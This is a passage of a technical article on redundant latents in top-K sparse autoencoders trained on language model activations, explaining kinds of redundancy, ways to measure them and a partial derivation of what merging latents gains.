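# Feature Redundancy in Top-K Sparse Autoencoders Trained on Language Model Activations

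## How a top-K sparse autoencoder works and what a redundant feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to make the internal state of a larger one readable. When a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in this literature, the vector has 768 entries. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions, and researchers hope that a person can name each item. In practice, some items in a trained dictionary are exact or near duplicates of one another, which is usually called feature redundancy.

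The term "redundant feature" is slightly inaccurate, because the redundancy is among latents. A *feature* is a property that the language model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". A *latent* is one item in the SAE's dictionary, and at best it captures a feature. Researchers often disagree about whether redundancy among latents also reflects something in the language model.

### Superposition and the aim of one latent per concept

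A dictionary is needed because most of the activation vector's 768 entries respond to several unrelated properties. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the vector has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which represent extra features as those features become sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs.

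In the simplest account each feature i has a direction $v_i$ of unit length, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the feature's current value $f_i$. A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so beyond n features some directions must overlap. Reading off feature i along its own direction then gives

$$\langle v_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,\langle v_i, v_j\rangle .$$

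The second term is interference, the leakage from other features that are nonzero on the same input. Sparsity keeps it tolerable. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. If they rarely occur together, a positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that in the two-feature case a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

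An SAE is meant to undo this packing. It has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, but it can use only a few of them at a time. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the ideal outcome as a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. It argues that if a layer holds a definite number of concepts at the chosen level of detail, an SAE with fewer latents than that must leave concepts out or make some latents cover several. An SAE with more must leave latents unused or give some concepts more than one latent. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model, and it changes with the level of detail, so nobody can simply set the width (the number of latents) to match.

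### The TopK autoencoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took an autoencoder design from 2013 and scaled it up to 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Let x be an activation vector with n entries and let the SAE have m latents. The encoder first subtracts a learned offset $b_{pre}$ and computes a score for every latent, and a selection step then keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero:

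$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big).$$

The decoder adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each weighted by its value, and puts the offset back:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre} = b_{pre} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the squared reconstruction error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 .$$

Suppose k is 3 and five latents score 4.1, 0.3, 2.7, 2.6 and 1.2 on some token. The autoencoder keeps 4.1, 2.7 and 2.6 and sets the other two to zero, so the latent that scored 1.2 contributes nothing, even if it was relevant.

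Every latent therefore has an encoder direction $w_i$, a row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues initialise the two directions to be parallel but let them diverge during training, and they rescale every decoder direction to unit length after each step. Two latents can therefore end up with the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs, or fire on the same inputs with different decoder directions, and the squared error has no term that penalises either case.

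Earlier SAEs had no selection step. Their training loss included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latent values. This penalty encourages zeros, but it also shrinks the remaining values and controls the number of active latents only indirectly. TopK removes the shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active latents, known as L0, directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested for shrinkage in the conference version of *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* by freezing the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimising only the nonzero values. The values tended to rise in the L1-trained autoencoders, as expected if the penalty had pushed them too low, but showed no such bias in the TopK autoencoders.

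The drawback of a fixed k is that even a token that carries almost no information gets exactly k latents. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keeps the B × k largest values across a batch of B tokens. The average stays at k latents per token, but individual tokens range from a single active latent (typically on the marker that opens a text) to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so whether a latent fires on a token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches.

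Both designs need protection against dead latents, those that never or almost never fire. A latent outside the selected set receives no training signal from the reconstruction error, so once it drops out it tends to stay out. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die when they took no precautions. Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss. Training flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for, typically, 10 million tokens, and then asks the highest-scoring dead latents (usually 512 of them) to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live ones left behind:

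$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction. This term enters the total loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. Together with the parallel start for encoder and decoder directions, it left only 7% of latents dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder. The device is still in use: *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to dictionaries that span several layers of a model. A revived latent is useful only if it finds something new to represent, though, and the auxiliary loss does not check for that.

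### What people mean by redundancy

Researchers use the term "redundant" loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers duplication under its own heading, separately from absorption and splitting. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) describes absorption and composition as producing redundant representations. Zhang and Wang use the term only for distinct latents with nearly identical decoder directions. These phenomena cause different problems and need different remedies, so it helps to separate them before counting redundant features.

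Two comparisons do most of the sorting. One is the decoder cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between $d_i$ and $d_j$, which is 1 when two latents write the same direction and 0 when their directions are perpendicular. The other compares firing:

$$\rho_{act}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}} ,$$

which is 0 when two latents never fire on the same token and 1 when their values always rise and fall in proportion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that neither quantity constrains the other, even for an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. Latents with identical decoder directions may never fire together, and latents with perpendicular ones may always do so. A claim that two latents are "the same" has to specify in which respect.

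*Exact duplicates* are the same in both. Imagine two latents that fire on the token "Monday", always with the same value z, and write the same direction. Their joint contribution is

$$z\,d_i + z\,d_j = z\,(d_i + d_j),$$

which a single latent could write on its own. As Zhang and Wang point out, this merger needs only the encoders to match. If one latent writes "animal" and another writes "grey", but both fire on "elephant" and nowhere else, one latent writing the sum would reconstruct the activation just as well. With exact duplicates there is not even a difference of meaning to lose. The second latent is pure waste.

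*Near-duplicates that fire together* are harder to dismiss. Say that two latents both respond to the names of weekdays, one slightly more strongly to "Monday" and the other to "Friday", and that their decoder cosine similarity is 0.9. Split each decoder direction into the part that they share, along a unit vector s midway between them, and a leftover r that points one way for the first latent and the opposite way for the second. When the latents fire with values a and b, they write

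$$a\,d_1 + b\,d_2 = 0.97\,(a+b)\,s + (a-b)\,r, \qquad \lVert r\rVert \approx 0.22 .$$

Almost all of the two latents' combined output lies along their shared direction, which one latent could supply. The second latent adds only control over the remainder, which is small because r is short and a and b are usually close. The second latent is therefore mostly redundant, but the remainder might be the only thing in the dictionary that distinguishes Monday from Friday, so someone has to examine it before deleting the latent.

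*Feature sharding* occurs when several latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang, who coined the term, illustrate it with a direction for colour that the SAE covers with several latents, each of which fires only when colour coincides with something unrelated, such as gendered language or a word's grammatical role. They also found an example in a TopK SAE trained on activations from the small open model Pythia-160M, where one latent fires on the definite article and another on possessive forms such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.74 for their decoder directions but only 0.21 for their encoder directions. In the test sample they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, and fired together on only 7 tokens.

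A shard is wasted as far as its written direction goes, because the dictionary holds several copies of that direction. But the pattern of firing still records the grammatical difference between "the" and "whose". Shards may also be needed for a geometric reason. Each latent has only one encoder direction, so if a feature appears in two quite different regions of activation space, no single latent may be able to fire in both without also firing on much of what lies between them.

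Confusingly, Suvorikova and colleagues call an idealised version of the same arrangement a split. In their model, one latent in the first SAE corresponds to several in the second, which all share its decoder direction and divide its inputs between them. A part's firing similarity to the original equals the square root of its share of the original's energy (its average squared value). A part with a quarter of the energy therefore scores 0.5 against the original. Two parts score 0 against each other, so comparing firing patterns alone would not reveal their common direction.

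Most of the literature uses *feature splitting* to mean the division of a feature into finer concepts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes it as a feature having one latent in a small SAE and two or more in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that is replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. These latents can carry real distinctions, since a language model has good reason to treat commas and question marks differently. The objection to splitting is that the general category may be what drives the model's behaviour, and that a wider dictionary may fill up with more selective versions of features the smaller one already had.

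In *feature absorption*, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, a "starts with E" latent fires on every token that begins with E except "elephant". A dedicated "elephant" latent fires there instead, and its decoder direction includes the "starts with E" component along with whatever is specific to elephants. The elephant latent is not redundant as a whole, because elephants are a separate concept, but one component of its direction duplicates the general latent. The general latent is also less reliable, because it now has exceptions that are not outwardly visible.

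*Feature composition* combines independent features into one latent. For example, a dictionary that already has latents for "red" and "square" gains a third for "red square". If the third direction is just the sum of the other two, the third latent is redundant because the first two can already represent "red square" together. But some combinations have a meaning of their own. Red Square in Moscow is not a red square, and a language model with information about Moscow presumably represents the place separately. The directions for "red" and "square" alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

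The last kind of redundancy arises when the feature is a continuous quantity. Suppose that a model represents the time of year as a position on a circle in its activation space. Four latents spaced 90 degrees apart can reproduce every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at once. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart, one for each month, can approximate every point with only one active at a time, with an error of at most 26% of the circle's radius. With 36 latents, the error falls below 9%. Neighbouring latents have a decoder cosine similarity of 0.87 in the set of twelve and 0.98 in the set of 36, so by that measure they are near-duplicates. Adding latents makes the reconstruction more accurate when only one is active, but those past the first four add no new concept.

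By the same arithmetic, the other kinds can also have high cosine similarity. If "red" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the "red square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, just above one of the thresholds that researchers use for calling latents near-duplicates. Comma and period latents that share a punctuation component twice as long as the part specific to each have a cosine of 0.8. So a high decoder cosine similarity can have several causes. *C²R* (2026), which adds a term to SAE training that merges redundant latents, uses the nearest neighbour in decoder space to choose its candidates, because forcing arbitrary pairs together would destroy distinct features. This is a sensible safeguard against merging unrelated latents, but it helps less with latents that are distinct but closely related, such as those for the comma and the period.

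### Width and active slots

An SAE has two limited resources, and the kinds of redundancy affect them differently. The first is width, the number of latents m in the dictionary, which is fixed before training. A latent that repeats another could have represented a missing feature instead. This loss is more serious when the dictionary lacks many features.

The second is the k active slots that each token gets. In the earlier example, five latents scored 4.1, 0.3, 2.7, 2.6 and 1.2, and k was 3. If the latents scoring 2.7 and 2.6 write the same direction, together they write 5.3 units of it and fill two slots. One latent with the value 5.3 would write the same thing and leave a slot for the latent at 1.2, which is instead left out of the token's description. At k = 32, a common setting, each such pair wastes one slot, or about 3% of the token's total. BatchTopK loosens the limit on individual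 tokens, but the wasted slot still comes out of the batch's total, and the latent that is left out may be one that would have been active on another token.

Only latents that fire together waste slots in this way. Shards use up width, but as long as one fires at a time they take no more slots than a single latent would. Absorption and composition save slots but use more width. "Elephant" and "red square" each need one active latent where a cleaner dictionary would use two. *A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider SAEs and in SAEs that allowed fewer active latents, which is where one would expect trading width for slots to help most. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case in a footnote. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would have no structure.

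## How redundancy is measured

Before counting the latents that waste width or slots, a researcher has to decide which latents repeat others. The measures used for this often give different results. Some compare the decoder directions of latents, while others compare the tokens on which latents fire, the descriptions that a language model gives of them, or whole dictionaries from separate training runs.

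### Comparing decoder directions

The cheapest measures need only the trained decoder. A latent's nearest-neighbour decoder cosine is its highest decoder cosine similarity with any other latent in the dictionary:

$$c_i = \max_{j\neq i}\frac{\langle d_i, d_j\rangle}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}.$$

Two summaries of these m values are common, the share of latents above a threshold θ and the mean:

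$$S_\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[c_i > \theta], \qquad \bar c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i .$$

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reports both measures, and the Switch SAE is a good test of them because its design should produce duplicates. It divides its dictionary among several small TopK autoencoders, called "experts", and sends each activation vector to only one of them, so a feature that occurs in the inputs of several experts needs a copy in each. With θ = 0.9, the share was about zero in ordinary TopK SAEs and 5 to 10% in Switch SAEs, so the measure does detect duplicates where there is a known reason for them.

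Mudide and colleagues infer that duplicates may reduce a Switch SAE's capacity by up to 10%. This is an upper limit because $S_\theta$ counts every member of a duplicate group, including the one worth keeping. The same 10% share could mean that 5% of the dictionary is surplus if the duplicates come in pairs, or 9% if they come in groups of ten.

The mean has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how many latents have copies. The mean nearest-neighbour similarity is 0.6 if half the latents have an exact copy and the other half have nearest neighbours at 0.2, but it is also 0.6 if every latent's nearest neighbour is at 0.6.

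In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used reconstruction error to choose a similarity threshold. They added latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE, both trained on GPT-2 small. Latents whose nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Those above 0.7 tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then included the same content twice in its reconstruction. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, they chose a threshold of 0.4. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore reasonable for GPT-2 small but may not transfer to other models.

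Even a good threshold misses some redundancy, because $c_i$ compares latents only in pairs. Suppose a latent writes an equally weighted sum of three perpendicular directions, each of which already has its own latent. Those three latents could together reproduce its output exactly, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.58.

Other measures start from all pairs of latents. Zhang and Wang define a redundancy rate as the share of pairs at or above the threshold,

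$$R_\theta = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[\cos(d_i,d_j)\ge\theta\big],$$

with θ = 0.7, which they take from the benchmark suite SAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, average the absolute cosine over all pairs without a threshold:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert .$$

$c_{dec}$ was designed to detect a wrongly chosen L0. When L0 is too low, each latent tends to absorb small components of features correlated with its own, and directions throughout the dictionary shift slightly towards or away from one another. Because $c_{dec}$ averages over all pairs, it detects these small, widespread shifts well but is very insensitive to duplicates, which affect few pairs.

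Maximum coherence, a quantity from the mathematics of sparse recovery, takes the single worst pair:

$$\mu = \max_{i\neq j}\lvert\cos(d_i,d_j)\rvert .$$

Mutual coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two latents' decoder directions, is useful for worst-case proofs. It is nearly useless for describing a trained dictionary, because one duplicated pair among millions of latents raises it to 1.

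### What chance alone produces

None of these numbers means much without knowing what unrelated directions would give. The cosine between two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036 when n is 768. But the nearest neighbour is the best of about m attempts, and the largest of m roughly normal values lies about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations above the average. So among random directions

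$$c_{chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{n}} .$$

The formula gives 0.16 for m = 24,576 and n = 768, the sizes that Mudide and colleagues used for GPT-2 small. This is a slight overestimate, and a finer approximation gives 0.15. The baseline grows slowly with the number of latents, reaching 0.19 for a million.

The same reasoning gives baselines for the other measures. The table compares a dictionary of this size made of random directions with two altered versions, one in which a single latent has an exact copy and one in which every latent has exactly one such copy.

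| Measure | Random directions | One duplicated pair | Every latent duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents above 0.7 | 0 | 0.008% | 100% |
| Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Maximum coherence | 0.23 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of pairs above 0.7 | 0 | 0.0000003% | 0.004% |
| Mean pairwise absolute cosine | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

In the last column, half the dictionary is surplus, but the mean pairwise cosine rises by only 0.00004 because the 12,288 duplicate pairs are averaged with 302 million ordinary ones. The share of pairs that are duplicates also rises, but it still looks negligible. This share falls as the dictionary gets wider, even when the share of duplicated latents stays the same, so it is a poor basis for comparing dictionaries of different widths.

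Random directions are an easy baseline to exceed, because a trained dictionary's directions may not spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If they effectively spread over only 100, chance neighbours would have a cosine of about 0.4. Measurements by Mudide and colleagues suggest a milder version of this effect. They found an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.2 between random blocks of an ordinary TopK SAE's latents, whereas the formula gives 0.14 for blocks of 1,536 latents, the size that matches one of their 16 experts. A cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that two latents are related. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in 768 dimensions, but the latents may still represent related concepts rather than the same one.

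### Decoders or encoders

All of these measures could use encoder directions instead. The encoder cosine is

$$\cos(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\langle w_i,w_j\rangle}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert},$$

and Zhang and Wang argue against using it to measure redundancy. Their main reason is that the encoder direction only controls firing, whereas they identify a latent's concept with what it writes. The two directions can be quite far apart. In the SAEs that they examined, the angle between a latent's own encoder and decoder was typically 24 to 50 degrees. At 50 degrees the cosine is 0.64, so a latent's encoder can be less similar to its own decoder than the decoders of two near-duplicates are to each other.

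Zhang and Wang also make a geometric argument. A language model's activation vectors cluster around a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder pointed close to that mean would fire on nearly every token. Because latents must fire sparsely, their encoders have to lie almost at right angles to the mean. They conclude that encoder directions cannot reliably line up with concepts.

This argument is less convincing. The median angle to the mean was 88 to 93 degrees for encoders and 90 to 94 degrees for decoders, so being nearly perpendicular to the mean does not distinguish encoders from decoders. Sparsity is also not needed to explain these angles, because in 768 dimensions about two-thirds of random directions fall within 2 degrees of perpendicular to any given line. A TopK autoencoder also subtracts a learned offset before it scores the latents, which can remove much of the common mean.

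A better objection to encoder cosine is that it treats all directions in activation space alike, whereas activations vary far more along some than others. Suppose the variance along one axis is 100 times that along each of two others, and two latents have encoder directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.87). Their cosine is only 0.25, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97 because the shared first axis dominates both. The two latents will therefore tend to fire together.

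Finally, Zhang and Wang argue that training already removes encoder duplicates because merging them saves an active latent, whereas latents with similar decoders but different encoders can persist because merging them does not. The best possible dictionary would have no encoder duplicates, but training may not find that dictionary. In Zhang and Wang's data, 29.9% of the pairs with similar decoders fired on mostly the same tokens, which is roughly the arrangement that sparsity should have eliminated.

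Decoder cosine is still the better first measure because it directly compares what latents contribute. However, it can miss latents that are redundant because they fire on the same inputs. The "animal" and "grey" latents that both fire only on "elephant" may have perpendicular decoders, in which case no decoder measure would flag them.

### Comparing when latents fire

The direct way to compare firing is to run text through the language model and the SAE and record the set of tokens $T_i$ on which each latent fires. Two ratios then describe how the sets overlap. Jaccard overlap divides the shared tokens by all the tokens on which at least one of the two fires. Containment divides them by one latent's own tokens:

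$$J(i,j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i\cup T_j|}, \qquad C(i\to j)=\frac{|T_i\cap T_j|}{|T_i|}.$$

Imagine three latents in a two-dimensional activation space, run on a text of ten tokens:

| Latent | Decoder direction | Fires on tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| C | (0.96, −0.28) | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

B and C both have a decoder cosine of 0.96 with A, so they are equally good candidates for a duplicate of A by that measure, but they fire on different tokens. A and B share four of the six tokens on which either fires, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.67 and containment is 0.8 in both directions. This makes B close to a duplicate of A. A and C share no tokens, so every overlap is zero, and C looks like a shard.

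If C fired only on tokens 1 and 2, all of its firings would fall inside A's, but only 40% of A's would fall inside C's. The Jaccard overlap would be 0.4, but two latents that overlap only in part could have the same value. The two containments, 1 and 0.4, show that C is nested inside A.

Zhang and Wang use these patterns to sort feature pairs into four categories. A pair is duplicate-like if both containments are at least 0.8, and nested-like if the larger containment is at least 0.8 and the smaller is at most 0.6. It is partition-like if the Jaccard overlap is at most 0.1 and both containments are at most 0.2. All other pairs are partial overlaps. A and B only just qualify as duplicate-like, and one more unshared token would make them a partial overlap. The cut-offs are conventions, like the decoder thresholds.

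Containment matters most when one latent fires far more often than the other. In the Pythia-160M example, the definite-article latent fires 316 times and the possessive latent 57 times, so their Jaccard overlap could not exceed 0.18 even if the definite-article latent fired every time the possessive one did. The actual Jaccard overlap is 0.019 and the containments are 0.02 and 0.12, so the pair is partition-like by either measure.

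Separate firing, however, is a reason to suspect sharding only when the two latents also have similar decoder directions. Most pairs of latents in a sparse dictionary rarely fire together, simply because they are about different things. Zhang and Wang compared the similar-decoder pairs with control pairs from the same SAEs that fired about as often but had decoder cosines below 0.3, and found that 80% of the control pairs were also partition-like.

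Firing lists depend on the text sampled, and a latent that fires only five times in the sample gives unstable ratios, so Zhang and Wang require at least 20 firings from each latent in a pair. The lists also ignore how strongly each latent fires. The firing similarity $\rho_{act}$ uses the activation values, so it can distinguish two latents that fire on the same tokens when one fires strongly wherever the other fires weakly.

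### Whether similar directions mean similar latents

Decoder cosine should agree with an independent judgement of meaning if it is used as a proxy for similarity of meaning. Researchers usually get that judgement by giving another language model passages that strongly activate a latent and having it write a short explanation of the latent. They then compare the explanations of different latents.

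Zhang and Wang compared the similarity of latents' explanations with their decoder cosines in 136 SAEs of seven designs. They used a sentence-embedding model to convert each explanation into a 384-number vector $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and measured the similarity of two explanations as $\cos(e_i,e_j)$. Across 95,206 pairs of latents, the Spearman correlation between explanation similarity and decoder cosine was 0.42, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the pairs in the same order. The correlation was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs, so the relationship is real. But 0.42 corresponds to only about 18% of the variation in ranks, so the decoder cosine is a weak guide to whether the explanations of an individual pair match.

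The correlation may be weak partly because of the explanations. The language model bases them on the contexts in which a latent fires, which depend on the latent's encoder. Two shards with nearly the same decoder direction should therefore get different explanations, one about "the" and the other about "whose", and these would lower the correlation even if both were accurate. Latents with different functions can also get similar explanations if the wording is vague. Several of the explanations that Zhang and Wang print begin "This feature detects patterns", and such stock phrases can make unrelated latents look more alike.

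In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found a stronger relationship between cosine similarity and the similarity of explanations for latents from two separately trained TopK SAEs. They paired latents across the SAEs and had a language model rate how similar the explanations in each pair were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.07 and 0.11 averaged 1.7, those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those above 0.58 averaged 8.3. However, each average comes from only 20 pairs, and the top group contains 83% of all the pairs. The test shows that explanations are more similar at a cosine of 0.9 than at 0.2, but not whether they are more similar at 0.95 than at 0.7, which is the distinction a redundancy threshold depends on.

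Leask and colleagues compared decoder cosine with how similarly latents fire, rather than with the similarity of their explanations. They paired latents from an SAE with 768 latents with latents from one with 1,536. For pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine predicted the similarity of their activations well, with an R² of 0.87, meaning that it accounted for 87% of the variation in that similarity. They preferred decoder cosine because it takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

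That result does not apply to duplicates within one TopK SAE. The latents in each pair came from different dictionaries, so one latent's firing did not affect whether the other fired. Within one dictionary, a latent that fires in certain contexts can make a similar latent unnecessary there, which is how shards come to have similar decoders but fire separately. Both SAEs were also small, with at most twice as many latents as activation dimensions, and used a sparsity penalty rather than TopK selection. In a wide TopK dictionary, latents with a high decoder cosine still need to have their firing lists compared.

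### Comparing separate training runs

Redundancy can also show up as disagreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. Song and colleagues measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It matches each latent in one dictionary with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the matching that gives the highest average absolute cosine:

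$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}(D,D') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lvert\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\rvert .$$

Here π runs over all one-to-one matchings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. The score is 1 if the dictionaries contain the same directions in any order. Because of the absolute value, two exactly opposite directions also count as a perfect match, although positive activations of the two latents would push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

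Redundancy can lower this score because the matching is one-to-one. Suppose one run learns two copies of a "Monday" latent and one "Friday" latent, while another learns one "Monday" and two "Friday" latents, and the "Monday" and "Friday" directions are perpendicular. Both dictionaries cover the same two concepts, but the spare "Monday" must be paired with the spare "Friday", so the score is 2/3.

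Song and colleagues saw a similar effect on artificial data with 80 true features. SAEs with 160 latents recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but their PW-MCC was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to "selection ambiguity": an SAE with spare latents can represent a feature in several comparably good ways, and each run may produce a different one. A high score is also easier to reach against the true features, because that comparison matches only 80 of the 160 latents, while PW-MCC includes them all.

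The score can also miss redundancy completely. If both runs learn two copies of "Monday" and two of "Friday", PW-MCC is 1. A low score need not mean redundancy, because SAEs with too few latents also learn different subsets of the features in different runs. When Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 latents on data with 800 true features, PW-MCC was 0.60. PW-MCC is best treated as a measure of stability. It can suggest that a dictionary has spare capacity, but it does not identify the surplus latents.

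Its baseline is also above zero, because two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.16. The pairs that scored between 0.07 and 0.11 in the explanation test fall below this baseline, probably because the algorithm had already matched those features' better partners to other features.

### Decomposing the decoder with a second SAE

Pairwise measures miss latents that repeat a combination of others. Leask and colleagues look for these with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder whose training examples are the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction as a sum of a few entries from a much smaller dictionary:

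$$d_i \approx b + \sum_{j} s_{ij}\,u_j .$$

The $u_j$ are the directions of the meta-latents, $b$ is an offset, and most of the weights $s_{ij}$ are zero. Leask and colleagues trained a BatchTopK meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the decoder of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents, allowing an average of four meta-latents per decoder direction. The meta-SAE decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E.

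To test whether the meta-latents active on a latent meaningfully describe it, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the explanations of those meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's explanation out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from the ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the wide dictionary therefore seem to be partly combinations of concepts that a narrower dictionary would represent separately.

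Latents that decompose this way are not necessarily redundant. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. If so, deleting the Einstein latent would lose information. As with an ordinary SAE, the result also depends on the number of meta-latents and how many may be active. Because the method uses only decoder directions, it gives an exact duplicate and a perfect shard the same decomposition.

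### An order for the checks

Researchers should start with the measures that take the least work. They should first remove latents that never fire, as Zhang and Wang do, and then compute the nearest-neighbour decoder cosine for each remaining latent. The full distribution of these cosines, compared with the chance baseline, is more informative than a single number. If a summary figure is necessary, the share of latents above a cosine threshold is worth reporting at several thresholds, such as the 0.6 to 0.9 that Zhang and Wang use.

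The share of latents that are redundant counts a latent that rarely fires as much as one that is almost always active. Zhang and Wang therefore also rank latents by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. They separately count similar pairs among the most dominant latents, where redundancy affects more of what an analyst will read.

The next step is to list where each latent fires, both for the high-cosine pairs and for control pairs that fire about as often but have low cosines. Duplicate-like pairs are candidates for merging. Someone has to read the contexts of nested and partition-like pairs, because only the contexts can show whether the latents draw a distinction worth keeping. In one BatchTopK SAE, Zhang and Wang found two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.76 that never fired together in fresh text. One fired on "they" and the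 other on "he" and "she". Reading the contexts does not always settle the question. When Zhang and Wang had a language model judge the contexts of all their partition-like pairs, without telling it how the pairs were selected, it rated the evidence insufficient for 51% of them.

Matching firing lists across the whole dictionary and training a meta-SAE can both find redundancy that decoder similarity misses. The first will find pairs like "animal" and "grey", and the second can identify latents that may combine others. A second training run takes the most compute and is the least specific check, so it can come last. Before deleting any latents, a researcher should merge the suspected duplicates and measure the reconstruction error again, including on tokens where the two latents differed.

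## Theory: why training permits duplicates and what they cost

A TopK autoencoder's loss has no term for duplicates, so training favors removing one only if that would lower the reconstruction error. This pressure can be strong for latents that fire together, because they waste active slots, but it is much weaker for shards, which waste only width.

### Merging latents that fire together

Any two latents that share an encoder can be merged into one without changing the reconstruction, as with the two "Monday" latents. Zhang and Wang describe the benefit as a lower sparsity penalty, but a TopK SAE has no such penalty, so the benefit has to come from the slot that merging frees. The derivation below uses only elementary algebra and is not from their paper.

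Let both latents have encoder direction w and value z on some token. Decoder directions have unit length, so the merged latent writes

$$d = \frac{d_i + d_j}{a}, \qquad a = \lVert d_i + d_j\rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2\cos(d_i,d_j)},$$

and has encoder direction $a\,w$. Its value is $az$, so it contributes $az\,d = z\,d_i + z\,d_j$, exactly what the two latents wrote before. The factor a is 2 for exact duplicates and 1.41 for perpendicular directions. In both cases the merged latent scores higher than either original did, so it keeps its place among the top k.

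The freed slot goes to the highest-scoring latent that had missed the cut. Call its direction $d_\ell$ and its value $z_\ell$. If e is the reconstruction error before the merger, the squared error afterwards is

$$\lVert e - z_\ell d_\ell\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2z_\ell\langle e, d_\ell\rangle + z_\ell^2 .$$

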